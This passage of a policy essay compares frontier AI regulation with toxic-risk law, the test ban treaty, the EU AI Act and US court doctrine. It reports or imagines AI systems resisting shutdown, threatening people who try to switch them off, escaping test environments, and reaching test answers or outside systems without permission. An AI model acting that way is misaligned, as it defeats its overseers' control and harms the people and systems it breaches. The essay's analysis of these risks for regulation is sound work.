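Proof also causes a problem when a legislature asks experts to settle a question that is partly about values. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, calls this problem a **science charade**, in which an agency exaggerates how much science contributed to a decision and so avoids answering for the policy choices in it.

She was writing about American limits on toxic chemicals. Congress typically told an agency to act where a substance posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency first had to turn that phrase into a number, such as one person harmed in a million, which is openly a policy choice. It then had to find the concentration that produces that risk, where the policy choices were harder to see. Experiments could show how many nasal tumours high doses of formaldehyde cause in laboratory mice, but not what low doses do to people, so somebody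 had to choose an assumption to get from one to the other. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for questions like this, which can be asked in scientific terms but which science can't answer.

Wagner found that agencies often gave these questions to their scientists without noticing that they were partly about policy. Cautious scientists kept looking for evidence that did not exist, and the limits were never set. Others filled the gaps with their own values and presented the result as scientific judgement. She argued that officials sometimes deliberately disguised the policy choice as science, because a decision that looks scientific is easier to defend in court and in politics.

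By 1987 agencies had issued less than 15% of the limits they needed under laws that relied on science. When Congress told them to base limits on the best available pollution controls instead, they finished about three times as many in the same time. Wagner blamed the charade for only part of the delay, and lawsuits or small budgets could explain some of the rest. James Conrad, a chemical industry lawyer with little reason to flatter her, called her thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases" in *The Reverse Science Charade* (2003).

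AI testers could face the same difficulty. Suppose they find that a model resists being shut down in 2 of 1,000 trials. They can measure that rate scientifically, but whether it is acceptable is a value choice, and nobody can fully establish whether the model will behave the same way after release. If a law tells testers only to approve "safe" models, they will have to settle both questions themselves, and the public may see only that the model passed.

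Wagner proposed requiring agencies to separate the science from the policy and having courts check the separation. Legislators could also write the acceptable failure rate into the law. But they would then have to argue openly about how much risk to accept, which many of them hoped to avoid by calling the bill technical.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Fear of fallout turned nuclear weapons testing into a health issue. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth. Many campaigners mainly wanted to stop the arms race, but fallout gave parents with no opinion on military strategy a reason to oppose the tests.

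The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. Its preamble states two aims, an end to all test explosions "for all time" and an end to radioactive contamination. The binding part deals mainly with contamination. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but bans an underground explosion only if it sends radioactive debris across a border.

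Before the signing, the three countries had carried out roughly 575 tests, about 460 of them in places where the treaty banned testing. Afterwards they tested only underground, carrying out roughly 1,200 tests before the last of the three stopped in 1992. Their combined average rose from about 32 tests a year to about 42, though that was far below the peak of more than 170 in 1962. France and China did not sign, and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

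The treaty gave parents who feared strontium in milk most of what they wanted, but it did much less for people who wanted to stop the development of new weapons, because designers could keep testing underground.

The fallout frame was probably not the main reason for that gap. The negotiators had tried for years to ban every test but could not agree on inspections. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from a distance, but a small underground one might pass for an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. President Kennedy also promised his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme to win their support. The frame did make the partial agreement look like a success. If the public had judged the treaty mainly as a way to stop the arms race, permission to go on testing underground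 would have been much harder to defend.

### The EU AI Act as product-safety law

European legislators had a legal reason to borrow the frame of product safety. The European Union has only the powers its member countries give it. It has no general power to pass laws protecting fundamental rights, but it can harmonise the rules for goods sold across its single market. The European Commission therefore based its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on product-safety law. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, object that this treats AI systems like lifts or children's toys, when many are closer to a bureaucracy making decisions about people.

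The Act depends heavily on a system's **intended purpose**, the use for which its provider designs and sells it. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks and train it on "sufficiently representative" data, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Before selling the software, the company must also carry out a **conformity assessment**, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Companies generally do this check themselves when the danger is to people's rights, but an outside assessor checks systems that could injure someone.

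The company can follow **harmonised standards**, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities then presume that it complies with the law. National authorities can still have the software taken off the market if it turns out to be dangerous.

All four kinds of distortion could occur here. Coverage depends partly on what the provider says its system is for. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, but not if it is meant only for convenience or efficiency. But a provider can't avoid coverage just by choosing the right label, because the definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people.

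The trigger for enforcement and the choice of enforcers also reflect product law. Kaminski and Selbst point out that a recall system allows some harm before anyone acts, while European courts usually ask whether someone's rights were violated at all. Finland gave a leading enforcement role to its transport and communications agency. Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities, which know more about rights, so the product frame did not fully determine who would enforce the Act. But people harmed by an AI system have no general right under the Act to sue its provider, as they would under EU data protection law.

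Proof of compliance is the hardest part of product regulation to transfer to AI. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* observes that product rules usually set physical or chemical limits, and that the AI Act contains almost no such numbers. Engineers on standards committees may therefore have to decide what counts as "sufficiently representative" data. That is partly a question of fairness, and settling it through a technical standard could become a science charade, in which a value judgment is presented as a scientific finding. Kaminski and Selbst call it "downright bizarre" to delegate decisions about fundamental rights to private bodies. As safeguards, they note that the Commission can reject a weak standard and write its own rules, and that people keep their rights under other European laws.

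Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that combining product safety with the protection of rights can fail because the two legal traditions have different structures. In an earlier version of the article, they compared the Act to a medley and warned that it might deliver too little of both. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) adds the practical difficulty that people know much less about managing risks to rights than risks to health and safety. It therefore recommends that regulators learn quickly from experience and adjust.

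### Models without a purpose

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while legislators were still working on the EU's AI Act. The model behind it could write a poem, screen job applicants or help with a cyberattack, so it had no single intended purpose to assess. Legislators added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". Providers of those models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

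But the legislators kept the existing definition of a serious incident, which was written for AI systems, meaning finished tools with a use, and not for the models inside them. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 fits this list badly. It involved roughly 1,200 AI agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. LawAI thinks serious harm to property is the only category that could plausibly apply, but lawyers seem to read "property" there as physical objects. Nothing physical broke, so on that narrow reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

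OpenAI told the AI Office anyway. Serious cybersecurity breaches also count under the Commission's guidelines and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed, but neither document binds the courts. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a public library of software packages with hundreds of their own, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident. LawAI suspects that the unclear definition was part of the reason, though OpenAI may simply have thought the incident was not serious enough.

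Product law also applies to things on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so the Act might not have covered that model on its own. LawAI argues that the Act covered the whole incident because a second model was involved, which OpenAI released to the public that month. An accident involving only internal models might go unreported.

The product frame made these gaps likely but not inevitable, because legislators could have rewritten the definition when they added the new chapter.

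### The delays of 2026

Because the Act relies on harmonised standards, companies had to wait for the standards bodies to write them. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on how providers manage quality, appeared only in October 2026.

By then legislators had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for listed uses such as recruitment will apply from December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts from August 2028, a year late. The amending regulation cites the missing standards and slow preparation by national governments as reasons.

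The chapter on general-purpose models, which borrows least from product law, kept to its timetable. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the chapter's duties have applied since August 2025 and that the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers can use the code of practice until there are standards for these models, which the Commission has not yet requested.

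Whether the delay took the Act further from its purpose depends on whose purpose you mean. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments delayed the requirements without fixing this. Someone who wanted protection from biased hiring software in August 2026 would complain about the delay itself.

The same amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent. A provider can break the ban even if it did not intend its system for that use, as long as such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Legislators can therefore look beyond a system's intended purpose in a product-safety law when they see a reason to.

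### Six cases and five versions of a rule

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* advises lawmakers to identify the harm, and whoever is best placed to prevent it, before they choose a rule. A constructed example shows what can happen when they choose the frame first. Imagine a rule whose underlying purpose is to stop AI agents from escaping human control. In each of these invented cases, an agent ignores an order to stop:

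- **Internal-only model:** A large developer uses the agent only for its own research, and it breaks out of its test environment.
- **Open weights:** A large developer publishes the agent's weights. A criminal removes the safeguards, uses the agent to attack a bank, and then can't stop it.
- **Harm to a minor:** A large developer sells the agent as a general assistant, and it threatens a 15-year-old who tries to switch it off.
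- **Harm to an adult:** The same agent makes the same threat to a 40-year-old.
- **Accident:** A large developer sells the agent to run warehouses, and it locks out the engineers. Nobody meant any harm.
- **Small developer:** A start-up sells an equally capable warehouse agent, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and it does the same.

Suppose legislators pass one of five versions of an AI safety rule. The medical version requires a licence for AI that provides health care. The child-protection version requires companies to stop their chatbots from manipulating or threatening minors. The product-safety version requires companies to have a system tested for its intended purpose before selling it. The security version requires pre-release tests of whether a model would help an attacker. The disclosure version applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires their developers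 to publish a plan for preventing loss of control and to report every failure.

In the table, "yes" means that the developer would have a duty aimed at the failure, not that the duty would prevent it.

| Case | Medical | Child protection | Product safety | Security misuse | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-only model | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Open weights | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
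| Harm to a minor | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm to an adult | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accident | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small developer | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The medical version does so badly because it copies the therapy laws. A version modelled on drug approval would be more like the product-safety version, and could also cover the internal model if developers needed permission before first running it. The open-weights case is unclear under product safety because the criminal changed the system, and a court might not hold the original developer responsible for the modified version.

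The disclosure version covers the most cases but has the weakest remedy. It would cover fewer if it copied SB 53's triggers, because a developer would not normally have to report a threat that injured nobody. Passing both the product-safety and disclosure versions would cover all six cases, but developers would still not have to test the internal model, which is the case most like the Hugging Face incident.

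A small change in wording can change which incidents must be reported. LawAI wants California to make frontier developers report incidents involving any of their models, including those below the computing threshold. That would cover large companies' smaller models, but a start-up that has never trained a model above the threshold would remain outside the law.

### Stepping stone or substitute

Supporters of a partial law can reply that it is a start, because it creates an office, trains some experts and gives legislators a text to amend. The EU has often worked this way. Kaminski and Selbst describe how its 1995 directive on data protection, which left countries to write their own laws, led to a binding regulation in 2016. Its 2000 directive on electronic commerce preceded the Digital Services Act of 2022. Kaminski and Selbst worry that the AI Act had no such predecessor, so people who press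 for changes to it will have less support to draw on.

Partial laws have sometimes led quickly to stronger ones. Parliament banned the supply of slaves to foreign colonies in 1806 and abolished the British slave trade entirely in 1807. Illinois used California's SB 53 as a template and added audits. California may soon strengthen SB 53 itself. After the Hugging Face incident, an executive order required state officials to recommend a wider version of SB 53's definition of the incidents that developers must report.

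The objection is that a partial law can use up the support for a full one. This is most likely when the law achieves its stated purpose. Once the three powers stopped releasing fallout into the air, parents had less reason to campaign against the tests that continued underground. Countries did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996, 33 years after the partial treaty, and it has still not come into force. The cold war and the dispute over inspections might have delayed a full ban just as long anyway, so the gap is only weak evidence that the partial treaty became a substitute for one.

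Researchers could test whether partial laws lead to stronger ones by taking every partial law of a given kind, counting how many grew stronger within, say, ten years, and comparing the results with places that passed nothing. This would be fairer than listing famous successes, because people remember the partial laws that led somewhere. Suppose 6 of 20 states with a disclosure law later gave officials the power to block a model, compared with 3 of 20 without one. That would suggest disclosure laws lead to stronger ones, but the states that passed them may have been keener on regulation from the start. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing states where a disclosure bill narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed.

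People's behaviour would provide earlier evidence. If a partial law is a stepping stone, we would expect its sponsors to introduce stronger bills, campaign groups to keep their members and donors, and officials to use what they learn to ask for more powers. If it has become a substitute for stronger rules, opponents will cite it as a reason to do nothing further, and legislators who voted for it will vote against the next bill. Researchers could look for both patterns in hearings and voting records, but they would find little evidence on frontier AI so far because the three state laws are so new.

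## How courts treat a rule whose stated purpose is doubted

Opponents who lose in the legislature can go to court, where a judge may ask whether the law does what its sponsors said it was for. If a borrowed frame has distorted the law, its defenders may struggle to show that it does. Judges rarely find that the stated purpose was a **pretext**, meaning that it was not the real purpose, because legislators may have voted for the same text for different reasons. More often, judges decide that the law does too little for its stated purpose to justify the harm it causes.

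### When judges ask for the real purpose

American judges leave most business regulation alone. Under **rational-basis review**, they uphold a law if it could serve any legitimate purpose, even one the legislators never had in mind. In 1955, for example, the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from replacing a customer's lenses without a prescription. The law protected eye doctors from competition, but the justices upheld it because they could think of health reasons for it.

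Judges are stricter when a law burdens certain constitutional rights or treats people differently by race or sex. The state must then defend its actual purpose and show that the law serves it. Virginia told the Supreme Court in 1996 that it kept women out of a state military college to offer students a wider choice of colleges. The Court ruled against Virginia, saying that a justification must be genuine and that lawyers can't invent one for the trial.

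Federal agencies also have to give their real reasons. In 2018 the commerce secretary said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting-rights law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that he had the power to ask the question but found his reason contrived. An agency that blocked an AI model could face the same objection.

### From protecting the fetus to protecting women

From 1973 until 2022, American states had a legal reason to describe abortion restrictions as health measures. They could not ban abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb, but they could regulate it for the patient's safety. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court also let them try to persuade a woman not to have an abortion, for instance by making her wait 24 hours. But they could not impose an **undue burden**, a rule whose purpose or effect was to put a substantial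 obstacle in her way. The Court said an unnecessary health regulation could be such a burden.

Siegel (2008) explains in *Dignity and the Politics of Protection* that campaigners also had political reasons for making the health argument. Reva Siegel, a Yale law professor, opposes these restrictions, but much of her evidence comes from their supporters' own writing.

In the 1970s and 1980s the anti-abortion movement mainly argued that abortion kills an unborn child. Volunteers at its pregnancy centres talked more about harm to the mother, because they were trying to dissuade individual women. In the 1980s a White House adviser, Dinesh D'Souza, urged the surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, to report that abortion damaged women's health. Koop strongly opposed abortion but refused, because he thought the evidence was too weak. He also believed that campaigners "lost their bearings" when they argued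 from the mother's health.

Movement leaders returned to the idea in the early 1990s, after *Casey*, Bill Clinton's election and violence at abortion clinics had set them back. Jack Willke, who had led the National Right to Life Committee, used polls and focus groups to find out why the old argument had stopped working. He found that the public thought the movement cared only about the fetus, so he adopted the slogan "Love Them Both". David Reardon, who published studies claiming that abortion caused psychological harm, wrote that many people were "too morally immature" to understand the argument about the unborn child, and that campaigners should first convince them that abortion hurts women.

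Psychologists and psychiatrists have extensively criticised Reardon's findings. But people can believe an argument they chose for its appeal, and both men explained their strategy in print, so it was closer to emphasis than concealment.

Clinic regulation went further by changing the rules as well as the reasons for them. Americans United for Life, which writes model bills for state legislators, offered a "Women's Health Protection Act" that required doctors to have ties to a local hospital. Greenhouse and Siegel report in *Casey and the Clinic Closings* that the group's 2015 handbook mentioned these ties 58 times.

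### Texas's HB 2

Texas passed the best-known of these laws, HB 2, in 2013. It required doctors who performed abortions to have **admitting privileges** (permission to admit and treat patients) at a hospital within 30 miles. Abortion clinics also had to meet the building and staffing standards of a surgical centre, even if they provided only pills.

Texas had about 40 abortion clinics before HB 2 and about 20 after the admitting-privileges rule took effect. The surgical-centre rule would have left at most eight.

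Doctors often failed to get admitting privileges for reasons unrelated to their skill. Some hospitals did not want to be associated with abortion. Others expected doctors to admit patients regularly, but abortion was so safe that providers had almost nobody to admit, as the Supreme Court noted in a passage quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*. Greenhouse and Siegel report that fewer than 1 in 2,000 early abortions led to a complication that needed a hospital visit.

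Texas also treated abortion more strictly than comparable procedures. Doctors who performed other outpatient surgery could still rely on an agreement with a colleague who had privileges, but HB 2 took that option away from abortion providers. Nearly three-quarters of the state's surgical centres had some exemption from the standards, while existing abortion clinics could not get one.

Public statements by officials made the health argument harder to defend. Lieutenant Governor David Dewhurst posted a map of the clinics that would close under SB 5, an earlier version of HB 2, and wrote "this is why!" He soon added that he supported both unborn life and women's health. Siegel and Greenhouse recount in *Symposium* that Texas first defended HB 2 in court as a health measure, then said it also protected fetal life, then returned to health alone. The second position was risky because, they argue,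 the law could protect fetal life only by closing clinics, which *Casey* did not allow.

Texas still had serious arguments for HB 2. Legislators passed it soon after a jury convicted Kermit Gosnell, a Philadelphia doctor who ran a filthy abortion clinic, of murdering three newborn babies and causing a patient's death. *What just happened?*, published by the ERLC, the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm, presents the law as a response to that scandal and describes its surgical-centre standards as common to most outpatient facilities. Hospitals also check a doctor's record before granting admitting privileges, so requiring those privileges could protect patients from a doctor the state medical board had missed.

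Earlier rulings also favoured Texas. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a Montana law that let only doctors perform abortions, and said states could reserve a task for licensed professionals even if others might do it equally well. Legislatures pass many safety rules before anyone has shown they work. Judges had reason to demand more evidence from Texas only because its rules burdened a constitutional right.

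### How the Supreme Court tested the health claim

The Supreme Court struck down both parts of HB 2 in June 2016 by five votes to three, as SCOTUSblog's *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* records. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, weighed the health benefits of each rule against the obstacle it created and found almost no benefit. Texas admitted that it had no evidence that the new privileges rule would have helped even one woman. Texas also let midwives deliver babies at home, although childbirth was 14 times as likely as abortion to kill the patient.

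Breyer also doubted that more rules would have stopped Gosnell, who had ignored the existing ones while Pennsylvania failed to inspect his clinic for more than 15 years. Texas already inspected its clinics every year. But the new rules clearly burdened women, who faced longer waits and some of whom had to travel more than 150 miles.

The majority never said that Texas had lied. It weighed the law's benefits against its burdens, so it could strike the law down without deciding what legislators had wanted. Judge Richard Posner had linked that weighing to motive in a Wisconsin case, where the state admitted that it required admitting privileges for no other outpatient procedure. He thought abortion's opponents revealed their aims by regulating a procedure that rarely led to an emergency. He also wrote that "the feebler the medical grounds", the more likely the burden was to be excessive.

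Justice Samuel Alito dissented, partly because he thought the clinics had not proved that HB 2 caused the closures. Some might have closed because a doctor retired or the state cut their funding. But 11 clinics closed on the day the privileges rule took effect, so other causes probably explain only some of the closures.

Louisiana copied Texas's privileges rule almost word for word. For more than 18 months, a trial judge there tracked four doctors' attempts to get privileges at 13 hospitals, which mostly failed. He found that the law would leave one clinic with one doctor for about 10,000 women a year. An appeals court thought some of the doctors had not really tried and that the hospitals' checks protected patients. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trial judge 5–4 in *June Medical Services L. L. C. v. Russo* (2020).

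By 2020, only four justices supported weighing a law's benefits against its burdens. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Invalidates Louisiana Admitting Privileges Law* (2020) explains that Chief Justice John Roberts provided the fifth vote against the law because he felt bound by the 2016 decision, which he still thought wrong. Roberts would have asked only how large an obstacle a law created. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that judges had no common scale for comparing benefits with burdens. His objection has some merit, but under Roberts's approach a state could impose a small burden for almost no health benefit.

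### After Dobbs

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. It applied rational-basis review to abortion laws and accepted both prenatal life and women's health as legitimate reasons for them, so states that wanted to close clinics no longer had to argue that their laws protected health.

Thirteen states, including Texas and Louisiana, had already passed bans that would take effect if the Court ruled this way. In 2014 Mississippi's governor, Phil Bryant, had said that the privileges requirement protected women's health, but also that "my goal is to end abortion in Mississippi". The state's last abortion clinic closed in July 2022. The quick move to bans suggests that many supporters of clinic rules had wanted to end abortion. Some may also have wanted clinics to be safe while abortion remained legal.

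Legislators returned to the health argument where courts still blocked abortion bans. In November 2024, a Wyoming judge struck down the state's bans under its constitution. A few months later, legislators required clinics that performed surgical abortions to become licensed surgical centres, and their doctors to have admitting privileges at a hospital within ten miles. Another judge blocked those rules in April 2025.

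### Child labour, civil rights and tobacco

A legislature may also state a different purpose because it has no power to pursue its real one. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that kept the products of child labour out of interstate trade. Congress responded with a tax of 10% on the yearly profits of companies that employed underage children. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Court ruled eight to one that the tax was really a penalty. Its terms made sense as a punishment but not as a way to raise money. A company owed the same 10% whether it employed one child for a day or 500 for a year, and owed nothing if it had honestly mistaken a child's age.

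Congress had more success with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1883 that Congress had no general power to forbid private discrimination, so Congress relied on its power over trade between states. The law also had a well-known moral purpose, but discrimination did affect that trade. About three-quarters of the guests at the Atlanta motel that challenged the law came from other states, and Congress had heard how hard it was for Black travellers to find a room. The Court upheld the law unanimously and said that the moral purpose did not weaken this evidence.

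The European Union's 1998 directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising fell between these two cases, because its stated trade purpose fit some provisions but not others. The EU's treaties let it harmonise national rules to help trade but not simply to protect health, and it adopted the ban as a trade measure. Germany sued, and in October 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled the directive. The judges accepted that banning tobacco advertising in magazines might help magazines cross borders, but not that banning branded ashtrays and café parasols helped trade.

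The court did not object to the health motive itself. In 2006 it upheld a narrower directive from 2003, covering advertising in the press, on radio and online, against a second German challenge. The EU AI Act relies on the same power over the single market, so a challenger could ask whether each of its provisions helps trade.

### AI laws in court

No court has yet ruled on a frontier AI law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), but large developers have little reason to sue over duties they can easily meet. Judges have begun to consider other AI laws, particularly where companies make free speech claims.

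If a chatbot's replies count as protected speech, a state will usually need strong evidence to restrict what they contain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let Sewell Setzer's mother pursue most of her claims against Character.AI. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The company later settled, so the court made no final ruling on that question.

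FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* argues that SB 1119, California's law on chatbots and children, repeats a mistake the Supreme Court corrected in 2011. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California had left violent cartoons and books alone, and the justices said this raised doubts about whether the state was pursuing the purpose it claimed.

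Exemptions that help a chatbot law pass could create the same problem. If Colorado's law covers one company's chatbot but exempts an equally risky one built into a search engine, the first company can question whether the state is serious about protecting children.

California could cite a more recent ruling, from June 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld by six votes to three a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The ruling helps to defend age checks more than California's rule against excessive flattery, because children have a right to hear most speech, though not to see pornography. Before that decision, technology companies often won early rulings against online safety laws. By September 2024 the trade group NetChoice had obtained temporary injunctions in nine of its ten suits, most of them about social media and child safety, according to LexisNexis'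 *NetChoice’s Leadership of Tech’s Legal Fights with States*.

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought several of the recent challenges. In April 2026 it sued over Colorado's SB 24-205, a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports xAI's complaint that the law was "billed as a consumer-protection measure" but contained no statement of purpose and no findings that such discrimination occurred.

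Under rational-basis review, Colorado would not have had to prove the actual purpose of its AI Act. But xAI argued that the law treated groups unequally because it exempted AI that companies used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. If a judge had accepted that this exemption was a racial classification, Colorado would have had to prove its actual purpose. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI's other claims concerned free speech, vague wording and the law's reach into other states.

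The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this was apparently the department's first attempt to void a state AI law since President Trump's order of December 2025. Colorado then repealed the law and replaced it with lighter disclosure rules for 2027. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) attributes the repeal to industry pressure and legal challenges, so a lawsuit can help weaken a law even if the state never has to prove the law's purpose at trial.

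In July xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI that turns ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. A judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether the company was likely to win, and xAI has appealed.

Another xAI suit may matter more to frontier developers. The company challenged a California law on disclosing training data, arguing that such rules force companies to reveal sensitive information, according to The News International's *Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI law, says rules restrict chatbot speech*. SB 53 also requires companies to publish information. Judges usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts but are warier of requiring opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media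 companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A frontier developer might similarly object to publishing its views on catastrophic risk.

Courts would therefore probably treat AI rules differently according to what they restrict:

| Rule | Likely test | What the state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Rational basis | Any plausible legitimate purpose |
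| Test a model before release | Probably rational basis, unless a judge treats the model or its output as speech | A plausible purpose, or stronger evidence if speech is at stake |
| Publish the results of safety tests | A lenient test for plain facts; a stricter one for opinions | A reasonable link between the disclosure and the state's purpose |
| Check users' ages to keep minors from sexual content | A middle standard | An important purpose, and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary |
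| Forbid a chatbot to express certain ideas to minors | Strict, if the replies count as protected speech | Strong evidence of harm and a narrowly written rule |

A borrowed purpose can therefore leave a state with the wrong evidence. Suppose legislators fear losing control of AI but limit AI agents through a law to protect minors. If a company challenges the law on free-speech grounds, the state will have to prove harm to minors, and tests showing that models escape from their developers' computers will not help. Texas borrowed a health purpose because *Casey* limited what it could do to protect fetal life. No similar ruling stops a state from trying to prevent an AI disaster, so a state has less to gain in court from borrowing a purpose for a frontier testing law.

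### Federal override and suits to stop development

The Justice Department's task force also plans to argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all of that pork came from other states. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's complaint in Colorado did not mention effects on other states. The argument about federal rules will remain difficult to make until Congress passes a law that frontier AI rules could conflict with.

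If Congress overrides state AI laws but exempts those that protect children, judges will have to decide which laws qualify. They faced a similar problem with nuclear power, because only the federal government may regulate radiation safety. In 1976 California halted new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. The state said its reason was economic, since a waste problem could make plants expensive or force them to close. The Supreme Court accepted that explanation in 1983 and declined to look for California's true motive.

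A state that limited chatbots' abilities and described the limit as child protection might hope for the same treatment. Its case would be weaker if the limit also covered models that no child could use.

Some plaintiffs want courts to restrict AI development without waiting for a new law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that online safety and consumer groups sued five leading companies in November to halt further development. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the suit accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence. Judges generally match an order to the harm a plaintiff proves, so evidence about teenagers would support limits on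 their use of ChatGPT more easily than limits on models OpenAI has not released.

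## Stating the feared danger openly

A state gains little in court by presenting a frontier testing rule as something else, so the rule's advocates could argue from the danger they fear. In the summer and autumn of 2026, many people did, warning that AI systems might escape human control and kill everyone. Members of Congress responded with bills, hearings and requests for meetings, but by early December Congress had not passed a law restricting frontier models.

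### From the Hugging Face incident to the ban bill

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the models reached a database that held answers to the test. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

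Other developers reported similar failures. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company. On 3 September, when Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence, Sanders's office cited these incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

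Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. WLRN reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

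Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Republican leaders controlled both chambers, however, and the House was about to begin a six-week recess. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Three days later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill anyway on 23 September.

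### Two bills about losing control

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out the terms of Lieu and Moran's bill. Sanders and Casar summarise their own bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Sanders (I), Casar (D) |
| Systems covered | Those that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Superintelligence; a temporary pause also covers other advanced AI |
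| Main duties | Keep the ability to stop the system; report incidents within 15 days | Never develop or deploy superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new federal department has rules |
| Government's power | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | The department would review advanced systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence |
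| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison; forced closure of companies |
| Status | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November | Introduced on 23 September; not passed by early December |

Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Lieu hopes to pass his before then, and his position is improving because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post in November. The Los Angeles Times wrote that Sanders and Casar's bill faced long odds.

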